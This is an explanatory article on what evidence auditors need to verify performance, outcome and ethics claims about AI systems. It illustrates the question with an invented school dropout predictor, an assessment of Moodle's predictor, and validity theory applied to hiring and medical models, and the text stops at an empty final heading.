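# Evidence needed to verify different kinds of claims about AI systems

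## What an AI audit checks and what counts as evidence

An AI audit is an independent examination that compares what people have said about an AI system with what the system does. The auditor may be an accountant, a regulator, a university researcher or a reporter. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again, and found racial bias in its scores. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), cases like this increased demand for audits elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act now provides for a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before they go into use and monitoring afterwards.

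*Assessing the Auditability of AI-integrating Systems* (Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, 2024) divides an audit into three steps. The auditor identifies the claims people have made about the system, collects evidence on them, and uses the evidence to confirm or reject each one. A claim is a statement about an AI system that someone else can try to confirm or refute. Evidence is any information the auditor relies on to reach a conclusion, such as a manual, a database or an interview. The audited party is the company or public body whose system the auditor examines.

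Auditability is the degree to which an independent person can obtain the evidence needed to check a claim about a system. It differs from transparency and explainability, though people often confuse them. Verma and colleagues use transparency for the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and explainability for how well people can understand how it reaches its decisions. A system can be weak on both and still be auditable if its owner kept good records and lets an auditor see them. Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, add that auditability depends on the question, because the auditor must be able to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering it. A system may therefore be auditable for one claim but not for another.

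### Three claims about one dropout predictor

Suppose a school uses software that warns teachers about pupils who seem likely to drop out, based on their attendance, grades and activity on the school's learning platform. The head teacher says the software is accurate, reduces dropout and treats pupils fairly.

"It is accurate" is a performance claim, meaning that the system's methods are sound and its outputs correct. Fernsel and colleagues call this validity, and they include whether a measurement captures the property it is said to measure (construct validity). "It reduces dropout" is an outcome claim, meaning that using the system changes results in the world. Fernsel and colleagues use the slightly broader term "utility", which also covers whether the system's functions help with the task at hand. "It treats pupils fairly" is an ethics claim, meaning that the system and its use comply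 with law or with stated moral or social norms. Ethics claims can arise from data protection law or from a school's own policy on accessibility or diversity.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. The school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 would drop out without help: 40 of the 200 who recently arrived from abroad, and 60 of the other 800.

The predictor might be accurate without reducing dropout or working equally well for all groups of pupils. It flags 100 of the 1,000 pupils, 80 of those flagged drop out, and its predictions are right for 960 pupils overall. But the teachers have no time to help the flagged pupils, so 100 pupils leave, as many as would have left without the software. The predictor also misses 18 of the 40 newcomers who leave, compared with 2 of the 60 other pupils who leave.

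Software that predicts dropout badly can still reduce it. Suppose the software flags 300 pupils, none of them newcomers, because it relies on two years of platform activity that newcomers do not have. Only 24 of the 300 would have dropped out, fewer than the 30 expected if a teacher picked 300 pupils at random. The school gives every flagged pupil a weekly tutor, the tutoring keeps 12 of the 24 in school, and dropout falls from 100 to 88. The outcome claim is true, at least compared with doing nothing, although the reduction came from the tutoring. The performance claim is false, and so is the ethics claim, since no newcomer got a tutor.

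If a programming fault makes a school's software choose at random which pupils to flag as likely to leave, every pupil has the same chance of being flagged. The school also tells families about the software and lets them refuse it. On one common understanding of fairness, the school has treated its pupils alike. But the warnings are worthless, and 100 pupils leave.

Confirming one of the head teacher's statements therefore does not confirm the others. To check accuracy, the auditor can compare the warnings with the enrolment register. To check the effect on dropout, the auditor also needs an estimate of what would have happened to the same pupils without the software (the counterfactual). Someone has to define fairness before anyone can check it.

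### Where claims come from, and why auditors restate them

Audited parties seldom supply a list of claims, so the auditor has to find them. Fernsel and colleagues recommend doing a general search, reading documents and interviewing the people responsible. Product documentation is a natural place to look for performance claims, such as a stated error rate. Outcome claims tend to appear in advertising and sales material, because schools buy this kind of software to keep their pupils. Ethics claims come from both a company's published principles and laws, which apply whether or not the company mentions them.

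Many of these statements are too vague to check. Fernsel and colleagues would consider an outcome claim adequate if it said that a system lowers the dropout risk in a specific course by a given percentage. Ethics claims are seldom that precise. Vendors and users leave them vague, so the auditor ends up deciding what they mean, and the auditor's own biases can affect the result.

The school's word "fairly" could mean that the predictor flags the same share of each group. If it flags 10 percent of each, it flags 20 newcomers and 80 others. But 40 newcomers are at risk of dropping out, so even if all 20 flags are correct, half of them are missed, while 80 flags are more than enough to cover all 60 of the others at risk. "Fairly" could also mean that a pupil at risk has the same chance of a warning in either group, and by that definition the same list of warnings is unfair. With this number of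 flags, the school could meet both definitions only by also missing at least half of the at-risk pupils who aren't newcomers.

For such cases, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests considering whether two materially different reports on the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under the law in question. If they could, the law is probably too vague to check against, and management must write down how it has applied the law to its own organisation and why. ICAEW suggests this test for laws and regulations, but it works as well for a company's published principles. The school might commit itself to the claim that, among pupils who dropped out last year, the share that the predictor had flagged differed by no more than five percentage points between newcomers and others.

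An auditor can check that sentence, but it is much narrower than what the head teacher said, and a parent who hears that the school passed a fairness audit may well have the broader promise in mind. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues quote, described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Restating the claim is part of that process, and whoever does the restating has much influence over the verdict.

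### Documentation, raw sources and logs

Fernsel and colleagues sort evidence by its form and what it concerns. Documentation consists of written accounts of the system, the model, the data or the process that produced them. Raw sources are the source code, the model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), and the data for training, testing or daily use. Logs are records that software makes automatically while people train, test or use the system.

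Each of these can concern the whole system (the software, its settings and the organisation's procedures), the model (the trained component that calculates a pupil's risk) or the data. The combinations for the school's predictor might look like this.

| | Documentation | Raw sources | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A manual that explains what the predictor does, its limits and the reasons for its design | The program's source code | A record of which teacher opened which warning, and when |
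| Model | A description of the algorithm, its parameters and its test results | The model's weights | The results of each training run, and every prediction with its date |
| Data | A note on where the attendance figures came from and how staff cleaned them | The pupil records for training and testing | A record of each import and each processing step |

Documentation is the easiest evidence to get and understand, so Fernsel and colleagues rank it as the most important. But it is the audited party's own account, and it is often incomplete. An auditor may need source code or logs to fill the gaps or to judge whether the documents are credible.

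Raw sources have a different weakness. The code can show that the program is capable of leaving newcomers out, but the auditor needs a log to learn whom it flagged last March and with which version of the model. A log contains only what someone set it up to record. Some sources are also unavailable. Privacy rules may keep pupil records from auditors, who sometimes have to use synthetic data instead. Owners of commercial hiring and policing software have refused outsiders both the code and the running system, so auditors had to build imitations and test those.

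The most important evidence for the outcome claim may not be in the table. Dropout figures from earlier years, or from a similar school without the software, are not part of the AI system, so auditors cannot get them from its code. The developer's documentation may include a commissioned study of the effect, but Fernsel and colleagues found none when they examined the dropout predictor in Moodle, a widely used learning platform.

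### The assurance engagement

Accountants have long used a procedure called an assurance engagement to vouch for statements about things other than money. Its main standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers checks on anything except past financial figures. An independent practitioner evaluates a subject matter against benchmarks, called criteria, and gathers enough evidence of good enough quality to support a written conclusion. The purpose is to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the subject matter.

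Much of the standard's value for AI comes from what it requires before the work starts. The practitioner must establish that the subject matter is appropriate, that the criteria are suitable and available to the report's readers, and that the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. If one of these conditions isn't met and the parties cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. The same rule applies when a client restricts the work so much that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion.

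Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if similarly qualified practitioners, working in similar circumstances, would reach reasonably consistent results using them. Different criteria can be suitable for the same subject. ICAEW gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one firm may measure by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. The standard distinguishes reasonable assurance from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance involves less work and ends in a weaker statement. According to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

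The school's accuracy claim is likely to pass this procedure. The warnings are the subject matter, the criterion could be that at least 75 of every 100 flagged pupils leave, and the school holds both the warnings and the enrolment register as evidence. The auditor would want data from a year in which flagged pupils got no extra help, because if help persuades pupils to stay, correct warnings look like mistakes. The outcome claim has a reasonably clear criterion, that fewer pupils leave than would have left otherwise, but there may be no evidence of how many would have left. The ethics claim can't be audited until someone defines fairness, because until then it has no suitable criterion.

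The American and Canadian accountants' bodies, the AICPA and CPA Canada, say in a joint report that the lack of suitable criteria for qualities such as explainability and fairness is one of the more prominent obstacles to assurance over AI, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. They also point out that many AI systems keep changing, so evidence from one date may not describe the system later.

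*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts the accountants' model of auditing to algorithms. Its "criterion audit" is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. Every criterion must allow the auditor to give an unambiguous opinion on whether the system satisfies it. The audit must end in a verdict, whereas an impact assessment may end in an open list of risks. The paper works out criteria for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. All six authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, and they have performed such audits themselves, so they have both practical experience and a stake in the matter.

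In a criterion audit, the auditor can test the system directly or review tests the audited party has run. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on reviewing tests, partly because it is more efficient and partly because auditors who run tests themselves may not be independent enough to judge them. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. A bigger limitation for the school is that a criterion audit starts from a law or standard, and usually none covers the claim that a piece of software reduces dropout.

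The market for AI assurance does not seem to be moving towards checking claims about outcomes. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects checks at developers to cover how a system functions, and checks at the organisations that use it to focus more on governance. The accountants' body ACCA, in a paper that CFOtech UK summarised, sorts AI assessments into governance, conformity and performance. The international standard ISO 42006:2025 sets requirements for audits of AI management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* notes that the standard does not cover assurance of individual AI systems. A school could therefore be certified for its procedures while using a predictor that is wrong half the time.

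### Other ways of dividing the ground

Several groups have divided the subject along other lines, and the division affects which questions an auditor is likely to think of.

Fernsel and colleagues draw heavily on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) for their notion of a checkable claim. At that time, many companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". They asked for evidence that makes a claim more or less likely to be true, not for mathematical proof.

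In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues sorted the means of verification into institutions, software and hardware. Institutional means include outside auditing and rewards for people who report flaws. Software means include audit trails and methods for interpreting models, and hardware means include secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. These categories help in deciding who has to build what, but they are less useful to an auditor checking a particular claim because they do not match claims to evidence. Brundage and colleagues also concentrated on safety, security, fairness and privacy, and said little about benefits such as lower dropout rates. They acknowledged that other claims need checking too and that some important claims cannot be verified at all. The paper's successors include *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers safety and security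 practices at the leading AI companies.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues divide evidence by how often it changes. Static artefacts are rarely updated documents, such as a record of design decisions. Dynamic artefacts are traces from training or from the live system, such as status and output logs. The scheme grew out of a project to extract key facts from environmental permits for a federal agency and another to pool health data from small companies on a shared platform. The auditors' questions in these projects included how confident the model was, on average, about each type of information over time, and whether the platform had run its consent check while collecting data.

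Separating documents from traces makes it easier to see how old the evidence is. A manual from September is a poor guide to a model retrained in January, and Waltersdorfer and colleagues want software to collect traces automatically so that auditors can repeat their checks at regular intervals. Training data and source code do not fit neatly into either category. The sample questions are also mostly about whether the system ran as intended. A model's average confidence can rise while its answers get worse, and a log entry for a consent check does not establish that anyone understood what they had agreed to.

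Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* starts instead from the people a system affects. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned and published the checklist. She submitted it in January 2023, and it does not necessarily reflect the Board's position. She argues that a model with excellent accuracy may still be inefficient or harmful in use. Her auditor therefore examines the whole process, from how data is drawn from the world, through the model and the resulting decision, to the decision's effects. At the school, this would include what a teacher does with a warning, which a test of the model alone would not cover.

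Galdon Clavell's long checklist includes a data protection impact assessment, a version history, false positive and false negative rates, log files, and an analysis of whether the organisation considered less intrusive options. Most of the questions are about whether a document or procedure exists, so a school could answer yes to nearly all of them even if its dropout rate had not changed. The impacts the auditor measures are mainly differences between groups of people, so the checklist provides stronger evidence for ethics claims than for outcome claims. Galdon Clavell also acknowledges that an audit starts from an existing system and does not prompt anyone to consider whether the system should exist.

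*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, aims to cover both how a system is built and its outcomes. The accounting firm PwC sponsored part of the work. The paper uses "audit" for a check on results, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for a wider check that includes how people built the system and continues through its life. Other authors use the two words differently. Lam and colleagues, for example, treat assurance as one purpose of an audit, so readers have to check each author's definitions.

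In this method, the assessors interview everyone from executives to end-users and collect data, code and models. They grade each aspect of the system twice, once for process and once for outcome, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Separate grades show when a careful team's tool fails or a careless team's tool happens to work, which a single grade would hide. If the assessors cannot get enough access, they record that as the overall result instead of guessing.

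"Outcome" means something different here than in the school's claim. Kim and colleagues assess outcomes using data, models and experimental results, which will usually show a school how well its model scored but only sometimes whether more pupils stayed. They also don't try to establish that a good process causes good outcomes. They tested the method on a tool for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, but didn't collect information on outcomes in either pilot. One person who worked with the housing tool said they wanted concrete information on its downstream impact but had no way to get it.

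## Matching each claim to documents, raw sources and logs

Fernsel and colleagues recommend that auditors start from the claim, rather than ask a company for everything it has or make do with what it has published. The auditor first works out which evidence is needed to verify the claim, then asks for the kind of access that would provide it.

The best argument for starting with the claim is that people who start with the available material tend to check whatever it covers. A vendor's test report is easy to get, and a school that starts with one may take a good score as an answer to its question about dropout. Starting with the claim reveals the gap before anyone pays for an audit. While building the system, a developer can also use the same list to decide which records to keep.

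Moodle is a good test of the method because anyone can read its source code. Fernsel and colleagues still concluded that an auditor could effectively check only three of the seven claims they had collected about its dropout predictor. Going through the claims one by one showed what was missing for each.

### From the claim to the means of access

After collecting the claims, the auditor decides what each one concerns and which form of evidence would settle it, starting with the documentation.

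Reading a manual takes no special access, but obtaining source code, data or logs often does. Fernsel and colleagues list three technical means of getting at such evidence:

- **A programming interface (API)** lets the auditor's own software communicate with the system. The auditor can use it to fetch raw data and logs, or to run a series of tests, such as submitting the records of invented pupils who differ in only one respect.
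- **Monitoring tools** track what goes into a system, what comes out and how the model behaves in between. They can reveal that a model has become less accurate since last year.
- **Explanations** show which factors led to a particular output, for example that missed assignments counted most towards a pupil's warning.

The auditor then judges whether the evidence is sufficient and accessible. Material on a university's server does not help if the university is unlikely to give the auditor access. The process assesses only whether an audit could succeed, although the documentation is sometimes enough to settle a claim immediately. Fernsel and colleagues acknowledge that the process takes considerable time when nobody has prepared the claims and evidence beforehand.

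### Seven claims about Moodle's predictor

*Audits for Trust*, the 2025 version of a study by Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, examines Moodle 4.3. Moodle supplies its dropout predictor untrained, and each school or university trains it on its own finished courses. Moodle's *Students at risk of dropping out* defines dropping out as having no activity in the last quarter of a course. The predictor uses two kinds of indicators. "Cognitive depth" runs from 0, for a student who has not opened an activity, to 5, for one who has revised or resubmitted work. "Social breadth" runs from 0, for no interaction, to 5, for interaction with people outside the class. Teachers see which students the model flags as at risk and can message them.

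The first performance claim comes from the software's developers. *A Supervised Learning framework for Learning Management Systems* (Monllao Olive, Huynh and colleagues, 2018) reported 92 percent accuracy for a model trained on past versions of the same course. It also called the model's accuracy and recall (the share of actual dropouts that the model flags) good for a production system, meaning one in everyday use. "Good" sets no threshold, and accuracy can mislead when few people drop out. In the invented school, where 100 of 1,000 pupils leave, a program that flagged nobody would be right about 90 percent of the pupils. The other performance claim is that cognitive depth and social breadth are valid indicators for predicting dropout.

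Fernsel and colleagues had less source material for the outcome claim. In Moodle's *Analytics*, the developers say they believe a full learning analytics system will help "not only predict events, but change them to be more positive". The auditors turned this into the much firmer claim that the predictor reduces dropout in online courses. They derived the four ethics claims from the AI principles that Moodle publishes for all its products.

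| Claim | Evidence needed | What was available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: the predictions are good enough | A test site with past course data, to repeat Moodle's evaluation; failing that, details of the evaluation, data and settings | The algorithms, the evaluation method and basic facts about the data, but no public test data | Not auditable |
| Performance: cognitive depth and social breadth are valid indicators | Studies supporting the indicators; explanations of predictions from a live site | An account of the theory, but no supporting studies | Not auditable |
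| Outcome: the predictor reduces dropout in online courses | Studies of its effect, or records of an evidence-based design process | The theory behind the indicators, but no studies of the effect | Not auditable |
| Ethics: users can see that an AI made the predictions | Documentation of the system's functions | Screenshots that mention uncertainty but not AI | Auditable, and false |
| Ethics: those concerned can decide whether to use the predictor | Documentation of the system's functions | Descriptions of choices for administrators and teachers, but apparently none for students | Auditable, and partly true |
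| Ethics: the predictor complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Documentation of privacy measures; source code | Little documentation, but all the code | Auditable through the code; no verdict yet |
| Ethics: the predictor works equally well for students of any location or financial background | Results for each group, with data on students' backgrounds | The code, but no results by group and no data on finances | Not auditable |

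### Missing test data and discarded predictions

The most reliable way to check whether the predictions are good enough would be to repeat the developers' evaluation. The auditor would need a Moodle site filled with records of past courses, and no suitable records are public. Inventing them is nearly impossible because the predictor uses linked records of enrolments and activities over time. Moodle also has no function for importing test data. The auditor therefore needs permission to use data from a working site, and that data will reflect that site's students.

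Access to such a site would solve only part of the problem. Moodle's "evaluation mode" trains a new model on some of the site's finished courses, tests it on the rest, and then discards both the model and its predictions. *Where Is the Evidence?*, by Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, points out that an auditor using this mode is testing a configuration, not the trained model that teachers use.

What remains is mainly a weighted F1 score and its standard deviation over ten rounds of training and testing. An F1 score combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged students who do drop out:

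F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A weighted score usually averages the F1 scores for leavers and stayers, weighting each by the size of its group. Moodle's *Using analytics* presents the weighted score as the model's accuracy.

The accurate predictor at the invented school has a weighted F1 score of 0.96 but misses nearly half of the newcomers who leave. It flags 100 pupils, including 80 of the 100 who leave, so its precision, recall and F1 score for leavers are all 0.8. Its F1 score for the 900 who stay is about 0.98, which raises the weighted average to 0.96. An auditor could find the missed newcomers in minutes from the individual predictions and the enrolment register, but not from the score alone.

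Live sites keep predictions, along with the indicators for each student and teachers' feedback on the warnings. But Moodle warns administrators that editing a model deletes all its previous predictions. A university that edits its model in March may therefore have no February predictions to show an auditor.

### Settings that appear only in the code

Without test data, the auditor can still ask whether the developers' own evaluation was sound. Fernsel and colleagues found the training algorithms and the evaluation method in the documentation, but not several fixed settings, including the number of passes through the training data, the size of each adjustment to the model and the number of examples it processes at a time. Moodle doesn't log these settings either, so the auditor has to look them up in the source code. The code doesn't show whether the developers considered other values or why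 they rejected them.

In *Introducing a Framework for Code based Fairness Audits of Learning Analytics Systems*, Tagharobi and Simbeck also found that Moodle's code cuts off the training data at 500 MB, a limit the documentation did not mention. The code does not check whether the remaining data is still diverse, so at a large university the model might learn mostly from whichever courses come before the cut. The evaluation mode's diversity check was also weak because it required only two examples of each outcome.

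Finding this took a lot of work. Tagharobi and Simbeck examined version 3.10.4, which has 2.6 million lines of code. They narrowed these to about 35,000 lines for learning analytics and went through some 1,300 functions by hand, partly because the code had few comments. An auditor with a small budget is unlikely to do the same, though nothing prevents it.

They also checked whether the predictor uses characteristics such as gender or ethnicity. Of the 113 functions that seemed relevant, two used personal details such as a name or picture, and neither affected the predictions. This is good evidence that Moodle's standard code does not discriminate directly, but much weaker evidence that the predictor works equally well for everyone, because each site trains its own model on its own students. At the invented school, one program missed every newcomer because it relied on two years of platform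 activity.

### Whether the indicators measure engagement

Moodle's indicators come from the Community of Inquiry, a theory of how people learn together online. One of its concepts, cognitive presence, is roughly how far students construct meaning through sustained communication. Researchers have usually assessed it by reading what students wrote. Moodle instead records whether a student has viewed an activity, submitted work, looked at feedback and so on, and compares this with the highest level the activity allows.

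Clicking through activities may be a reasonable substitute for engagement, but Fernsel and colleagues found no studies from Moodle to support this. On a live site, an auditor could use Moodle's explanations to see which indicators influenced each prediction. The explanations would show that the model relies on an indicator, and perhaps that the indicator helps to predict dropout, but not that clicking through activities measures engagement.

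None of the seven claims covers the definition of dropout, although every accuracy figure depends on it. Unless a site tracks course completion, a student who finishes all the work early and stops logging in counts as a dropout, while one who opens a single page in the last quarter does not. An auditor who starts from claims may not think to check something important if nobody has made a claim about it.

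### The three auditable claims

Based on the findings for each claim, the three auditable claims are about labelling, choice and data protection. All three are ethics claims, which are usually the vaguest kind, but an auditor can learn much about these three from documentation and code because they mostly concern what the software displays, what it lets people do and how it handles their data. The remaining ethics claim is about how well the model works for different students, and auditing it involved the same obstacles as auditing the claim about good predictions.

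The evidence a claim needs therefore seems to depend more on its subject than on whether it belongs under performance, outcomes or ethics. Fernsel and colleagues partly allow for this, since they write that the necessary evidence also depends on how specific a claim is.

Moodle's promise about labelling, that users will always know when AI is in use, was auditable but false. In the screenshots that Fernsel and colleagues examined, Moodle tells teachers that its predictions are uncertain but not that an AI system calculated them.

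Moodle's claim that it gives both institutions and learners a choice was partly true. Administrators can turn the predictor off, and teachers can decide what to do with its warnings, but students apparently cannot opt out.

Fernsel and colleagues reached no verdict on the GDPR claim. In the documentation, they found only two relevant measures, anonymous data exports and administrator control over who can see the predictions. They concluded that only analyzing the source code could settle the question. Even that may not be enough, because compliance also depends on what a school tells its students, how long it keeps their records and what legal basis it has for using them. Fernsel and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment leaves out the institution that runs the system.

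The claims that failed the assessment may still be true. Moodle's predictor might be accurate, and it might keep many students in their courses, but the auditors didn't have the evidence to tell.

### Adding the missing access

Moodle is open source, so outsiders can add some of the missing access themselves. Fernsel and colleagues wrote a plugin called LaLA, short for "Let's audit Learning Analytics". It gives auditors their own role on a Moodle site and stores each trained model with its configuration and data. Auditors can import test data and download the raw predictions. To protect students, the plugin replaces identifying details with codes and deletes the collected data if it covers fewer than three users.

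With the plugin, an auditor at the invented school could count how many newcomers the predictor missed. Someone would still have to collect representative test data, which the plugin does not provide. Only the vendor could add such functions to closed-source commercial software.

Tools that retrofit access also need updating when the software changes. According to Moodle's *Let's audit Learning Analytics* (2024), the plugin's February 2024 release supports Moodle 4.0 to 4.3. In 2025 Moodle's developers removed the PHP component that did the machine learning by default from the core software for version 5.0. A developer explained in Moodle's *Remove mlbackend_php plugin from core* that the library it depended on no longer had a maintainer. He doubted that many sites used the component, but knew of no statistics. According to Moodle's *Re-enable Analytics on install*, the developers also switched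 learning analytics off on new installations because of the removal.

Moodle's *Analytics settings* describes the PHP component as the default and part of the core software. An auditor who relied on that page without checking the version could assess a component that the site no longer has. The verdicts on version 4.3 may not hold for later versions either.

### A prototype with narrower claims

In the 2024 version of their study, Fernsel and colleagues also assessed a research prototype that predicts dropout from an introductory computer science course. It uses activity logs and students' own reports of their motivation and aptitude. The researchers who built it had made five claims:

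- The models predict dropout well.
- Adding students' own reports makes early predictions more accurate.
- The predictions help to find struggling students in time to support them.
- The models are transparent.
- The system puts privacy first.

The prototype had no logs, API or monitoring tools, but its builders had published an article, the code and enough data to run it. They reported F1 scores and balanced accuracy, which averages the share of leavers and the share of stayers that a model identifies correctly. A program that flagged nobody would score only 50 percent on this measure. They also compared predictions with and without the students' own reports, and found that the reports helped most in the first weeks of the course.

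Fernsel and colleagues judged that the article and code were enough to audit the builders' claims about the system. This seems a little generous. By their own account, the builders had not explained how the system protects privacy, so an auditor would need more information on its design. The transparency claim also holds mainly for experts, who can see how much weight the simpler of the two models gives each factor. The builders acknowledged that teachers would not find this a usable explanation.

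Still, the prototype did better than Moodle, partly because its builders claimed less. They wrote about one course at one university during one period, whereas Moodle offers its predictor for courses that have never run on the site before. The builders also claimed only that the prototype was useful for finding struggling students, and they supported this by citing earlier research. That research may show that early detection is a good idea, but it cannot show that this prototype helped anyone.

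The case also suggests that, for a small system that nobody uses every day, publishing the code and data can replace an API and monitoring tools.

### Judging usefulness by correct predictions

The framework is weakest on outcome claims. If there are no studies of a system's effect, Fernsel and colleagues suggest that the auditor may verify its usefulness from a live site's records, by checking whether students dropped out and whether Moodle had predicted it. But this checks the system's performance rather than its effect.

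Correct predictions are not evidence that the predictor reduces dropout, which was the claim in the audit. The suggestion still makes some sense under their broad definition of utility, since a teacher deciding whom to phone is better off with a correct list than an incorrect one.

They can even support the wrong conclusion, because successful help makes correct warnings look like mistakes. If tutors at the invented school persuaded all 80 at-risk pupils on the accurate predictor's list to stay, the number of dropouts would fall from 100 to 20, but none of the warnings would come true. An auditor who judged usefulness by correct predictions would therefore rate this school below one that ignored the list.

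The records are also limited as evidence because they may partly reflect teachers' opinions, since teachers can mark a warning as correct, not applicable or incorrectly flagged. Fernsel and colleagues also point out that this feedback can become training data for later models. If teachers tend to mark certain students' warnings as wrong, a later model may learn to overlook those students.

Fernsel and colleagues leave Moodle's outcome claim unconfirmed rather than using this fallback to approve it. They also say that developers usually test usefulness in extensive pilots. A pilot can provide the right evidence if it compares students whose teachers received warnings with similar students whose teachers did not.

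### One claim in two categories

Fernsel and colleagues list equal performance across groups as an ethics claim, but it is also a performance claim. To check it, the auditor needs the same predictions and dropout records as for overall accuracy, plus each student's group. The ethical part is deciding which groups matter, which errors to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

Fernsel and colleagues also narrowed Moodle's original promise when they reworded it for their audit. Moodle commits to making learning safe, efficient and accessible for everyone, "regardless of their location or financial situation". The auditors turned this into a claim about how well the model predicts for each group. A model could be equally accurate for rich and poor students even if only the rich students had time to accept the help that followed.

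Even the narrower claim is hard to check. Students can enter their location in Moodle, but Fernsel and colleagues found that the software does not record their financial situation. To test the claim, a university would have to collect this sensitive information from its students, which could make it harder to comply with data protection law.

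## What a test result entitles a company to claim

Suppose an auditor obtained the individual predictions, the dropout records and a large set of past courses, all of which were missing in the Moodle case. The auditor could then count how often the predictor was right, but would still have to determine whether that count supports what a school tells parents. More records of the same kind may not settle that.

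Long before AI, psychologists had to decide what a person's test score shows. According to Samuel Messick's theory of testing, people should validate the inferences they draw from a score rather than the test itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies this theory to automatic measures of machine-written text. Under Messick's theory, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is valid only for particular interpretations and uses of its scores.

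Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a strong case for holding AI systems to the same rule when they affect people's jobs, health care or schooling. Their main argument is that the same records can fit incompatible explanations. Let o stand for everything an employer has recorded about its staff, and z for something it cannot observe, such as diligence. Any proposed link between the two, q(z | o), gives a joint distribution:

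p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

All these distributions imply the same records, p(o). In one, most of the people who left early were careless, while in another most of them had better offers. Both fit the records perfectly, so collecting ten times as many records of the same kind would not help the employer choose between them. The employer needs a different kind of evidence or an assumption it can defend.

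Inspecting the model doesn't solve this either, just as Moodle's explanations of its predictions were not evidence that clicks measure engagement. A company can therefore have complete logs, published code and accurate predictions and still have no grounds for its claims about a person.

### Predicting how long staff stay

Mukundan and colleagues' main example is an employer with a model that predicts whether someone will stay in a job for a year. The model performs well on past employees. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer plans to reject low scorers automatically.

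Construct validity is whether a model measures the property it is said to measure. A model that predicts how long employees stay could predict every departure correctly without measuring diligence, because retention depends on working conditions and other employers' offers as well as on the employees themselves. Managers' performance ratings would not settle whether the model measures diligence, because they also reflect how managers judge and supervise their staff. If the ratings and the retention figures agree, they may share a bias.

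Internal validity concerns whether the evidence supports the relationship the employer asserts, within the setting it studied. Researchers usually reserve the term for claims about causes, but Mukundan and colleagues use it more broadly. For example, a prestigious degree may predict good ratings because both reflect earlier advantages and access to better assignments. The employer can still use the degree to forecast ratings, but it has no basis for treating it as a sign of diligence.

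Leaving out a relevant fact can distort such a relationship by a calculable amount. Suppose students' results at university (Y) depend on their admission test scores (X₁) and the quality of their schools (X₂):

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε

If an analyst leaves out school quality, the estimated slope for test scores changes from β₁ to

b₁ = β₁ + β₂ Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

For example, if β₁ is 0.5, β₂ is 2 and the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.1, the slope becomes 0.7. Two-sevenths of the apparent effect of test scores then reflects differences between schools. The shorter model may still predict results well, but a university that interpreted a low score as a limited capacity to learn would mistake the effects of poor schooling for a lack of ability.

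External validity concerns whether the evidence applies to the people, places and times for which the system will be used. The employer knows how long its past recruits stayed, but not how long the applicants it rejected would have stayed. A 2018 study that Mukundan and colleagues cite found a similar problem with models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could exploit clues specific to a hospital. Randomly dividing one hospital's images into a training set and a test set would not reveal this, because both sets would contain the same clues.

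The employer also assumes that rejecting low scorers will improve recruitment, which is an outcome claim and needs its own evidence.

### Detecting eye disease in photographs

Mukundan and colleagues contrast the hiring model with software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues tested such software on photographs that ophthalmologists had graded. It found most of the cases that needed referral (high sensitivity) and cleared most of the others (high specificity).

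The hiring model might have equally good figures. But retinopathy has a clinical definition and visible signs in the retina, so there is a biological reason to expect a photograph to show it. The employer has no comparable reason to expect length of employment to reflect diligence.

The test supports only the claim that the software can detect retinopathy needing referral in photographs like those in the study. A clinic needs evidence that the software works on its own patients, and on images of the quality it produces, before letting the software guide referrals or treatment. Ophthalmologists also disagree about how to grade some photographs, which limits the reliability of the reference grades.

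General-purpose models raise the same questions, though what counts as success is often less obvious. A summary of a medical record may read well and be mostly accurate, yet turn a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy". In a 2025 study cited by Mukundan and colleagues, Williams and colleagues checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. They found invented information in 42 percent and clinically relevant omissions in 47 percent, though they rated the average potential harm as low. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but they show why a hospital should not infer from a readability score that a summary preserves what a doctor needs to know.

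### The Validity Case

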